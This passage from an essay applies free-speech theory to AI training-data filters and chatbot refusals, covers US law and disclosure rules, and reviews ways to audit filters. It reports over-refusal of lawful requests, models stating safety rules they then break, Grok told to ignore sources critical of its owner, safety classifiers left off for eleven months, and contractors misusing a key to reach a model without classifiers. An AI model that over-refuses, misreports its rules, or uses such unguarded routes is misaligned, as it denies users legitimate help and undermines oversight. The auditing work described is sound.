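A filter on AI research can also weaken those critics. They may have to train models and run experiments on them to show that the filter catches harmless work, or that it slows safety research more than dangerous research. If the filter keeps them from using the best available model for that work, the developer has made its own judgment harder to refute. The effect is limited as long as researchers can use other models and the published literature, but it would be much greater if every leading developer adopted the same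 restriction.

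## Open challenge, and whose freedom a filter restricts

Mill's argument from fallibility would not apply to a developer who somehow knew that its filter removed only falsehoods. Free-expression theory has several other arguments, some of which would apply even then. Each depends on its own premise about the restricted material or the people who restrict it, and a premise may hold for a filter on political opinions but not for one on weapons research.

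### Dead dogma and partial truth

Mill thought that suppressing a false opinion also harms the people who hold the true one. If nobody challenges their belief, they forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means, and it becomes a "dead dogma". A commentary on The Victorian Web calls this the "Necessity of Error Argument". Mill's main example was the Christianity of his own day. He wrote that believers agreed that the poor are blessed but took their real standards from their nation, class or profession.

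Mill argues that people must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", not just in a teacher's summary. This matters for training data because a model that has learned about opposition to vaccines only from doctors' rebuttals can probably list the claims but may not put them as a worried parent would. A nurse using the model to practice answering that parent would then face a weaker opponent. Longpre and colleagues found something similar with toxicity, where models trained on the most heavily filtered data were the worst at recognizing it.

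This argument applies only if there is something to be said on both sides of the subject and the filter removes so much that people seldom meet the other side. Mill exempted mathematics because the wrong side has no arguments. A protocol for growing a virus has no other side either, so a weapons filter doesn't meet the first condition. A filter on politics or disputed medicine might meet both if people came to rely on chatbots for most of what they know about the subject.

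Mill also considered the reply that only experts need to know the opposing case. The Catholic Church, he wrote, let trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, while other believers needed special permission that was hard to get. Mill objected that this arrangement gives the elite more knowledge without more freedom and leaves everyone else with neither. Developers' programs for verified users work in much the same way. Mill's objection is strong for political ideas, which every voter has to judge, but weak for virology protocols, which hardly anyone needs to understand their own beliefs.

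Mill thought that rival opinions most commonly each hold part of the truth. He believed Rousseau's attack on civilization contained more error than the views it opposed, but also the truths those views lacked. People who press neglected truths are usually one-sided, so they tend to exaggerate them. A filter that judges whole documents can therefore remove the truth along with the error. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to remove stories about evil machines also removed most other discussion of AI, including serious writing about how AI might go wrong.

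This second argument holds only if the removed text contains something true that the remaining text lacks. Developers can check this by reading a sample of what they remove. Quality filters deserve the most suspicion here because they favor pages that resemble a chosen set of good examples, and an unpopular view may well come from people who write differently.

### The marketplace of ideas

In *Areopagitica* (1644), John Milton attacked a law that required printers to get a license before publishing. He asked who had ever known truth to lose to falsehood "in a free and open encounter." In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Russian immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in the competition of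 the market. Later writers called this the marketplace of ideas.

The case for open challenge assumes that true ideas tend to win when people can hear all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, few scholars still believe that open debate inevitably leads to the truth, because psychologists and behavioral economists have found serious limits to human reasoning. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) tracked about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

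The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer attacked the premise in *Free Speech: A Philosophical Enquiry* (1982), pointing out how readily people have accepted arguments for oppressing other races. Yudof (1984), in *In Search of a Free Speech Principle*, a review of the book, replied that such cases refute only the claim that truth always wins, and that truth might still gain on balance. Some evidence supports this more modest claim. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and argue against it with specific evidence. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

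The best defense of the marketplace of ideas is that open discussion is better at finding the truth than an arbiter who suppresses what seems false. On the encyclopedia's reading, Mill thought no more than this. A critic of open debate therefore has to show that a particular filter would do better, and the evidence that people reason badly also applies to the people who write filters.

Even so, training data is not much like a market. Readers of several newspapers can compare them, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, and every developer has to choose the mixture of text behind that answer. Yudof quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that adults tell children the earth is round instead of inviting them to weigh the evidence when they grow up. Schauer sensibly suggests that open debate matters more when the truth is less certain. A developer loses little by removing a thousand copies of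 a flat-earth pamphlet, but could lose a lot by removing one side of a dispute about immigration.

### The listener's autonomy

If a government bans a book because readers might find it convincing, it treats adults like children. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon turned this complaint into a principle in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that a government may not justify restricting speech on the grounds that the audience will come to hold false beliefs, or that they will do something harmful because the speaker convinced them it was worth doing. He thought that people who regard themselves as autonomous could not let the state decide for them what is true or what is worth doing.

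The principle does not protect all information. Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who finds an easy way to make nerve gas at home and hands out the recipe. He thought the law could stop the inventor, just as it could stop someone handing out cans of the gas. The recipe gives people who already want to kill a means of doing it, rather than persuading anyone to kill.

The table applies this distinction to reasons that developers or governments might give for a filter.

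| Reason for the filter | Route to the harm | Does the 1972 principle reject the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| A user could make a weapon | The text supplies a means | No |
| A user could believe a false medical claim | The text changes a belief | Yes |
| Users could join a banned protest | The text persuades people to act | Yes |
| The model could insult users | Reading the text is unpleasant | No |
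| The model could learn to misbehave | The text changes a model, not a listener | No |

The principle of listener autonomy therefore does not undermine the strongest reason for filtering, but it is a much more serious objection to filters on misinformation and politics.

Scanlon's argument also assumes a censor who claims authority over citizens, which most AI developers don't. Someone who chooses a chatbot knowing that it avoids fringe medicine has already used their own judgment. Users can't make that choice when the criteria are hidden, so a developer that secretly steers them away from a view comes closer to what Scanlon opposed, although it still can't punish anyone for reading other sources.

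In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls his earlier appeal to autonomy as the foundation of free speech "mistaken", partly because it is far too broad. A general ban on restricting speech to prevent false beliefs would rule out laws against false advertising, which exist for that purpose. He also complains that people use "autonomy" to mean several things, including a capacity to decide well, freedom from interference, and responsibility for one's own beliefs.

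Scanlon now starts from people's interests. Speakers want ways to reach others, audiences want information and opinions, and everyone benefits from healthy politics and culture. He finds a restriction objectionable if giving someone the power to impose it threatens those interests. He still thinks governments must not restrict political speech to prevent false beliefs, because that power would plainly threaten people's interest in making up their own minds.

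This version is messier but more useful for judging developers, because it doesn't depend on a claim of authority. A filter on advertisements for fake cures hardly threatens an audience's interests, but a filter that made a popular chatbot avoid one party's arguments would, even with no government involved. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) still defends the 1972 argument and uses it to support broad tolerance of expression, though he notes that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

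### The censor's incompetence and self-interest

Schauer's preferred argument is that governments are unusually bad at regulating speech. The officials who decide which political speech to punish are often the people it criticizes, so they are judging their own case. This argument does not require speech to be especially valuable.

Whittington (2024), in *Should We Trust the Censor?*, points out that anyone who makes a rule about speech must also decide who will apply it. Even if he were sure that some kind of speech was worthless, he would hesitate to ban it, because he expects censors to be overzealous and biased. In the United States, for example, courts once let the police arrest people for "fighting words", insults likely to start a fight. Several of the cases that later reached the Supreme Court involved people who had insulted the police.

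Schauer admits that he has no hard evidence that officials censor too much out of self-interest. Yudof complains that Schauer demanded such evidence from every other argument. Yudof also objects that governments do many things badly, so their incompetence matters here only if speech has some value that bad regulation would destroy. He thinks uncertainty about the truth, distrust of officials and the needs of democracy make a stronger case together than any does alone.

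Whittington lists technology company employees among the possible censors, but says the question of trust is most pressing for the state, which can use force. Whether a developer meets Schauer's premise depends largely on the subject. Its only stake in whether spam is filtered is making a better product. Its interests conflict over weapons, because an attack would be ruinous but unnecessary blocks annoy paying customers. It is a judge in its own cause when the subject is a rival's research or criticism of its owner. Grok was instructed to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk, as one would expect from Schauer's argument.

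Developers also have a subtler bias towards caution, because an offensive answer can become a news story about the company, while a needless refusal mostly affects the user. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, by the policy consultant Caroline De Cock, cites an article by Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech. They found that major chatbots readily wrote arguments for one side on subjects such as transgender rights and European colonialism but refused to write them for the other. They attributed refusals like these to fear of bad press and legal liability. The finding describes an earlier generation of models and doesn't prove that self-interest caused the refusals, but developers still have the same incentive.

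Pressure from customers corrects some of this bias. Anthropic loosened its biology filter for Fable 5 after two months, and it had strong commercial reasons to do so. But customers can object only to filters they notice, and those who share a developer's politics may not mind a filter that favors their side.

### Who holds the claim

A filter can affect the people who wrote the removed text, the users who ask questions, the developer and, on some views, the model itself. Their claims differ, and a person can reject one while accepting another.

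An author whose page is filtered out of training data has a fairly weak claim, because the page is still online and no writer has a general right to a place in someone else's product. Many authors have sued to keep their work out of training data. The best case for authors rests on what Scanlon calls the interests of participants, who need some means of reaching an audience. If most people came to read the web only through chatbots, exclusion from every major model would be much like removal from every library. Even then, excluding one page would rarely matter, but systematically excluding a dialect or a political movement would.

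Users have a better claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ban on Karl Marx's *Capital*. Because Marx is dead, the ban would most wrong the living adults who want to read the book. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that anyone forced to choose between speaking and hearing everyone else would choose to hear. Users also speak through models, for instance when they ask for help with a letter to a newspaper, so a refusal can affect their speech too.

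In the Blog of the APA article on listening, Étienne Brown tests the user's claim on two imaginary laws. One bans chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for example by giving instructions for weapons. The other bans chatbots unless their developers can show they are politically unbiased. If the right to information means the state must leave people alone, both laws restrict it, although safety might justify the first. But the philosopher Rubén Marciel bases the right on citizens' interest in being well informed and in having well-informed neighbors. On that basis, Brown notes, the right might require state regulation. A user's claim therefore doesn't automatically favor fewer filters.

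The developer claims that choosing what its product will produce is a form of speech, and this is the claim most likely to succeed in an American court.

The claim that a filter restricts the model's own freedom is the most speculative. Brown cites the philosopher Christian List, who argues that AI systems can't have moral rights of their own because they lack consciousness, and Eric Schwitzgebel, who expects theories of consciousness to disagree about AI for a long time. The legal scholars Toni Massaro and Helen Norton made a better case for legal protection in *Siri-ously?* (2016). They argued that much of free-speech theory concerns the value of speech to listeners and the danger of government control, neither of which requires a human speaker. Their argument protects a model's answers for the sake of the people who receive them, so it mostly supports the user's claim.

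Even if models had rights, it would be hard to say when a filter violated them. An output filter that cut off an answer might silence the model. But data filtering and refusal training help form whatever views the model has, so there is no earlier opinion for them to silence.

### Private conversations and crowds

De Cock argues that chatbots should face fewer restrictions than social networks. A post can reach millions of people who didn't ask for it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is closer to writing in a notebook or trying out ideas on a friend. She writes that a company that blocks ideas in these conversations interferes with freedom of thought as well as speech.

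This is a good argument against filtering for offence, since the novelist who asks for a bigot's dialogue is the only person who sees it. It is also a good argument against treating every unpopular question as a risk to the public.

Some harms, such as those from a weapon recipe, can occur without a crowd, and privacy can make other harms worse. Yudof lists factors that affect whether a speech causes violence, including how much the audience trusts the speaker, whether it hears conflicting messages and whether it has time to think. A chatbot user has more time to think than Mill's mob outside the corn dealer's house. But the user may trust the chatbot deeply, and nobody else is there to disagree. For a suicidal teenager, such a private conversation can be more dangerous than a public forum where somebody might object.

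One reader of De Cock's article also objected that a private answer faces public scrutiny as soon as someone posts a screenshot. That justifies some caution about things like fake quotations from real people, but not refusing to explain an idea, since the user could just as easily publish a page from a library book.

Because each conversation is private, it is also hard to see how many people a filter affects. If ten million people ask about the same war, the developer's choices shape all ten million private conversations. A newspaper with that many readers would print an edition that critics could examine.

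### When the filter is the developer's speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, so a user can't normally invoke it against a company that refuses to answer. But a company may be able to invoke it against a government that tries to change its filter.

The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could moderate posts. Texas, for example, barred them from removing posts for their viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered, without finally striking down either law. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms "are making expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and arrange other people's posts in a feed. A state may not override those choices just because it wants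 a better balance of views.

A developer that selects training text and decides which answers to allow seems to have at least as good a claim to editorial control as a platform that arranges users' posts. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that current doctrine protects AI-generated content even when it does harm, and that states probably can't dictate how platforms moderate. She traces this to the 1970s, when the Court began to care less about the free circulation of information and more about editorial control.

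Mei thinks the doctrine leads here, but not that it should. She warns that the First Amendment could become "a generalized veto on governance itself", blocking laws meant to protect children or elections. The best reply, drawn from Schauer's argument, is that a government that can order a developer to loosen a bad filter can also order it to tighten a good one, and officials have more to gain from controlling political answers than most companies do. The same doctrine would probably defeat a general law requiring politically neutral chatbots, though a government has more freedom to set conditions for what it buys. The doctrine may also complicate laws that require developers to disclose their filtering.

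#### Cases on AI output

Courts have been less sure that a chatbot's words are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbot he had used heavily. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Federal judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not resolve the question.

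In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. People who use AI to express themselves have a simpler free-speech claim. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a man who had made a parody video with an AI-generated voice challenged a California law on deceptive election content, and a federal judge blocked the law.

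In these cases, a developer defending a filter wants to say that the model's answers express the company's own choices, but when an answer hurts someone, the developer would rather say that nobody at the company chose those words. Both claims can be true, because people at the company choose the rules but not every sentence. A court could therefore protect a developer's decision to block a subject without giving the same protection to everything the model writes.

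#### Is training expressive?

Brown thinks that training a model is at least as expressive as writing moderation guidelines. He gives the example of a developer that trains a chatbot to tell suicidal users to seek professional help. The developer has a view about what people in danger ought to hear and uses the model to convey it.

He also gives the case against. On the usual legal account, conduct is expressive if it is meant to convey a particular message and the audience would probably understand it. Few people would see a message in a spam filter. The case for treating a hidden filter as expressive is even weaker, because people can't understand a message from a filter they don't know about.

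The law protects editors' decisions to reject articles, even though editors don't tell readers which ones they rejected. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the organizers of a parade could exclude a group even though the parade had no single clear message. The ruling helps developers who select training data for its content, but it helps much less with removing duplicates, which expresses nothing about any subject.

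Automation also makes it less clear that filtering is expressive. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. With a filter such as Anthropic's, people write the list of what to block, a model writes the examples, and a classifier makes each decision. The list may well express the company's views, but mistakenly blocking a question like "What is protein?" doesn't express anyone's. Some filtering is probably expressive and some is not, so a court should ask what the developer was choosing rather than whether training in general is speech.

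### A few filters and a billion users

Few people worry when a small magazine rejects an article. AI filters seem different because a few companies apply them to more than a billion users. This concentration is a separate premise. It increases the number of people affected by a mistake and may leave them without an alternative, but it doesn't make any single decision worse.

The best support for the premise is Mill's fear of social pressure, which he thought "leaves fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression. Blasi thinks the dominant social media companies can rival the law's influence on opinion. If he is right, a leading AI developer could too, and its models write answers as well as select them.

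The best reply is that users can go elsewhere. Whittington describes how American cities had official boards that censored films until the film industry and the courts persuaded local governments to leave ratings to the industry. Parents who distrust the industry's ratings can use another service that shares their values. Models compete in a similar way, and a commenter on Techdirt points out that people can modify open models as they like. Claude refused the researcher's question about saponin, but Kimi and DeepSeek gave good answers.

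How well this reply works depends on how different the filters are. Suppose five chatbots each wrongly refuse 10% of harmless questions about a sensitive subject. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse the same question only once in 100,000 times, but if they use the same classifier, all five will refuse one question in ten. Developers do share blocklists, quality classifiers and ready-made guardrails, so the true figure is probably in between. Counting companies is therefore a poor way to measure choice. A better way would be to give many models the same harmless questions and count those that none of them answers.

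Some users can't switch, such as people whose employer offers only Copilot, and others don't know they should. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, although users can pay another company to run them.

American courts have rarely accepted a company's size as a reason to override its editorial choices. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, despite the argument that a few companies controlled the news. The Court made an exception in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), upholding a rule that cable companies must carry local stations, because a cable company controlled the wire into a subscriber's home and could cut off rival channels. AI developers don't have that kind of control as long as users can switch models in a minute, but a company whose model came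 built into most phones and office software might come closer to it.

Competition also weakens the safety case for a filter, since wrongdoers can switch models as easily as honest users can. A developer can't defend a weapons filter by saying both that honest users have good alternatives and that wrongdoers have none, unless the alternatives check who is asking or the filter covers abilities that other models lack. If other models lack those abilities, honest users can't get them elsewhere, so the developer owes them a much better justification than a magazine owes a rejected author.

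## Disclosure and independent testing

Anyone with accounts on the leading chatbots can count the harmless questions that all of them refuse. But only the developers have the evidence a tester needs to find out why the chatbots refuse, or what data was removed before training.

### What a tester needs

Suppose a developer has used a chemical-weapons classifier to remove 10 million documents from its training data. A university team that wants to know whether the filter removed the right documents would ask for five things.

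| Evidence | What the team can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule, with borderline examples | Decide whether each removal was a mistake | The team can say that it would have kept a text, but not that the filter broke its own rule |
| Random samples of removed and kept texts | Estimate how much the filter wrongly removes and how much it misses | The team has to guess from the model's answers |
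| The threshold, and each text's score | Work out what a looser or stricter filter would have done | The team can judge this setting but can't tell whether a better one was available |
| Error rates by topic and group | Find heavy losses in a small subject or dialect | The team has an average, which can hide them |
| A comparison model trained without the filter | Measure what the model lost | The team can show which texts disappeared, but not that the model is worse for it |

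The Allen Institute for AI supplied the second item by releasing copies of C4 with and without Google's word list applied, which is why outsiders know so much about that filter. *Deep Ignorance* supplied the fifth item by releasing an unfiltered model along with the filtered ones. A commercial developer could train two small models for testers, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To allow tests of an output filter, it only has to let testers use the same model with the filter off.

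If a developer will hand over only one item, the random sample of removed texts is probably the most useful. The team can at least use it to estimate what share of the removals looks wrong by its own published standard.

### How much a random sample proves

Suppose the team reads 300 removed documents chosen at random and finds no mistakes. If a share p of all the removals were mistakes, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

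(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

A team that checks a random sample of 300 removed documents and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all removals are mistakes. When a sample contains no mistakes, dividing 3 by the sample size gives this limit. If the team had found three mistakes, the limit would be about 2.6%. The total number of removals makes almost no difference, so the same sample is as informative about 10 billion removals as about 10 million.

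Checking 300 randomly chosen removed documents takes little work, and if the team finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the filter is wrong about less than 1% of removals. But if the filter removed 10 million documents, 1% is still 100,000, and they could all be about the same subject. If only six of the 300 documents concern tropical medicine, finding no mistakes among those six shows, with the same confidence, only that the error rate for that subject is below about 39%. To get the 1% limit for tropical medicine, the team needs to check 300 randomly chosen removed documents on that subject and find no mistakes.

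The test is much weaker for finding what a filter missed. If 300 randomly chosen *kept* documents contain no weapons material, up to 1% of all kept documents could still be dangerous. That would be 10 million documents in a collection of a billion, far more than anyone needs to learn to make a weapon. For rare material, the team should instead read documents that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, which requires access to the scores.

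The team also has to draw the sample itself, since 300 documents picked by the developer would prove nothing about the rest. The readers have to be able to recognize mistakes, too. If they miss half of them, the limit doubles to 2%.

### Testing by asking questions

Most outside testers have none of this evidence, so they send a model many questions and study the answers.

#### Refusals and silent omissions

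A model can avoid a subject without refusing, by leaving out information. Noels and colleagues tried to measure this in a study of how 14 models describe political figures. They asked each model to "Tell me about" each person, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports, and analyzed 156,486 answers.

About 3.3% of the answers were classed as refusals, and their form gives some clue to the mechanism. An error message, or an identical stock reply about many different people, suggests a separate output filter, while a refusal in the model's own words suggests training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, and the two Russian models often gave stock replies. The automated judge wrongly counted some answers as refusals, such as Gemini's reply that there were two famous people called Michael Collins.

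Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what a complete answer would include. The researchers based this on what most of the models included. They had another model read each description and record any praise or accusation related to international crimes, human rights or the UN's development goals. If descriptions from at least 80% of the models accused a politician of a war crime, for example, the researchers counted an omission for any model that didn't mention it. In English, GPT-4o left out at least one crime that met this threshold for 9% of the 310 people from developed countries outside the United States to whom the test applied.

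Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted information about them at a high rate, so a test of refusals alone would have made it look open. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the models agreed on an accusation for only nine of the 57 people born in China, and because Wenxiaoyan writes short answers, which omit more information of every kind.

The method also can't detect an omission that several models share. If three of the 14 models leave out an accusation, agreement falls to 79% and the study counts no omission. It can therefore detect one developer's unusual filter but not a filter that much of the industry has copied, which users can't avoid by switching models.

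#### Changes from week to week

Most audits test a model once, but developers often change their filters. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test about every two weeks and publishes the results. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each page, and counted how often the models refused.

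GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 only 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's free text classifier flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence. One flagged page, about Joe Biden's family, described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may not be a big step towards openness. Page length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models would have refused a little over 1%. However, a model's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of the cause. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated more than 380 longer ones.

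Repeating the test revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. Each topic had at most ten pages, so these large percentage changes reflect only a few pages. The rise on abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

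Models also answer somewhat randomly, so a page may fail one week by chance. The researchers checked this by sending GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in all four earlier rounds. If the chance of refusal had been 75% all along, the chance of the page getting through all four rounds would have been 1 in 256, so the model or its filter had very probably changed. The test can't show why, and the Texas bill may have had nothing to do with it.

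The results also overstate what users lose, because a model that won't repeat an article word for word may still summarize it, as GPT-5 often offered to do.

#### Models against their own rules

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their safety rules on 45 subjects and then checked whether the models followed those rules. For each subject, each model answered five questions, such as when it would refuse and whether a fictional setting would change its answer. Another model sorted the stated rules into absolute refusals, rules with exceptions, and rules too vague to test. Mittal then sent the four models thousands of requests from public test sets, in fresh conversations, which produced 47,496 results.

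| Model | Stated rules too vague to test | How often behavior matched the stated rule | Refused harmful requests | Refused reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 29% | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 29% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 25% | 56% | 19% |

In most of the mismatches, a model said it would always refuse and then complied. Some of the subjects were hardly dangerous. DeepSeek, for example, said it would never help with religious proselytizing and then did. o4-mini was the most consistent model, probably partly because it refused so much. It refused every request in a set of prompts that Mittal describes as harmless but toxic-looking.

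The study also has technical problems. DeepSeek-V3.1, which judged the rules and the unclear answers, was one of the models tested, although the study says it was not. The study identified most refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and its reworded requests came from a test set that includes translations. If the phrases were all in English, a refusal in Tamil would have counted as compliance.

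The larger limitation is that a model's description of its rules is not the developer's policy. A model learns to refuse from examples and may describe the result badly, much as a fluent speaker may state a grammar rule wrongly. The study is therefore good evidence that asking a chatbot is an unreliable way to find out what its filter does. To test whether a developer follows its published rules, a tester should compare them with the model's answers.

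#### Ranking chatbots on free expression

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ranked eight leading models in its 2025 report *"That Violates My Policies"*, based partly on their developers' published policies and partly on how the models handled contentious but lawful requests. xAI's Grok 4 came first and Alibaba's Qwen3 last. In a 2024 study, the think tank found that six chatbots refused more than 40% of 140 contentious but lawful requests.

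A ranking gives developers a reason to fix needless refusals, and newspapers will report it. But a combined score depends on how much weight its designers give to each part, and it rewards a model for answering even when the answer is unfair. In early 2025, Grok was told to ignore sources critical of its owner. A model with that instruction could still do well on a test of refusals if it answered every question.

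#### What questions can't reveal

If a model gives a poor answer about smallpox, the developer may have removed virology from its training data, trained it to be evasive or secretly weakened the answer. The model may also be bad at virology. A tester who has only the answer usually can't tell which explanation is right. Error messages sometimes reveal an output filter, but filtering the training data doesn't produce any.

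Testers may also be studying a version that few people use, because they mostly send questions through the API, the connection that developers sell to programmers, and its filters can differ from the app's. Noels and colleagues had to question Gemini a second time because the original data came from a version with most of its safety filters off. Dai and colleagues had to imitate ChatGPT by combining results from OpenAI's models and its separate classifier.

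Testers also cannot work out how many people a filter affects, because only the developer knows what people ask. If a model refuses 1.2% of a set of Wikipedia pages, testers cannot infer that it refuses 1.2% of users' requests.

### What the law makes developers disclose

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, they must describe their main sources of data and, for text collected from the web, list the largest 10% of the site addresses they used. An outsider could see from that list if a major newspaper or medical site is missing.

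The template requires much less detail about filtering. The developer has to describe in general terms how it removed content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse images, and it can leave out trade secrets. It doesn't have to explain how it filtered lawful material. A developer could therefore remove most text about virology, or most text in a dialect, and still publish a complete summary without mentioning the removal.

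Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep a form describing how they cleaned and filtered their data, and to show it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public can't see the form. Most of the large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers of new models have had to publish a summary since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since August 2026.

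#### California

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists twelve subjects that developers must cover on their websites, including where the training data came from, whether it contains personal information and when they collected it.

One of the twelve is about filtering. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires developers to disclose "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data, and the intended purpose of any such changes. An earlier draft, summarized in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required "a description" of the cleaning. Under the final wording, a developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered its data to improve quality and safety, which would provide none of the five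 things the university team wanted.

xAI is challenging even this modest law in court. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which a state has more freedom to require. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 but had not published a decision as of November 28, so developers still have to comply.

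The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a free-speech advocate, filed a brief supporting the law that xAI opposes. According to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and transparency laws can change that.

A law requiring developers to disclose their filtering rules would be more useful to testers but harder to defend in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A law requiring an AI developer to say what it counts as "harmful" text might fail for the same reason. A requirement to publish numbers, such as the share of medical pages a filter removed, looks safer because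 the developer wouldn't have to give an opinion about what is harmful.

### Eleven months with the filter off

Outsiders cannot discover some failures by asking questions. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

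A tester who asked Claude a dangerous question through the app or the API during those months would have met a working filter and missed the fault. An auditor who asked for the record of flagged chats would have missed it too, because the faulty setting had also switched off the record. A lack of flagged chats can mean that nobody is asking for weapons or that the chats aren't being checked.

An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers scored. The two totals should match, and a difference of 133 million would have been hard to overlook. This check reveals nothing about the threshold or the rule, so developers could let auditors run it without helping an attacker.

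The gap still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first risk report, which did not address the contractor platforms as a source of risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the report's section on automated AI research (METR, 2026), so it had no reason to examine the biology filters. An outside review can easily miss a failure if the company decides what the reviewer looks at.

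Anthropic learned much more by having a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every contractor message afterwards than it would have from a random sample. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing wrong, there could still have been up to 133,000 bad ones. But the search could find only the dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 recognized. Some of the contractors' conversations were deliberate safety tests, so Anthropic could estimate how many dangerous conversations the model missed by checking what share of the tests seeking dangerous biology it flagged.

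The company concluded that the gap very probably did not increase the risk in practice, but that it is now more likely to have other gaps it doesn't know about. Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route with no classifier on it, rather than a clever wording. He also credits Anthropic for disclosing mistakes it could have kept quiet. Rivals that have disclosed no such gap may have better systems, or may not have looked for gaps.

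### Access and legal protection for testers

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, one of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, with no biology classifiers to block their requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

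People who notice problems with filtering need to be able to report them safely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at large AI developers, mainly employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. A contractor who rates chatbot answers and notices that nothing ever gets blocked would probably not be protected.

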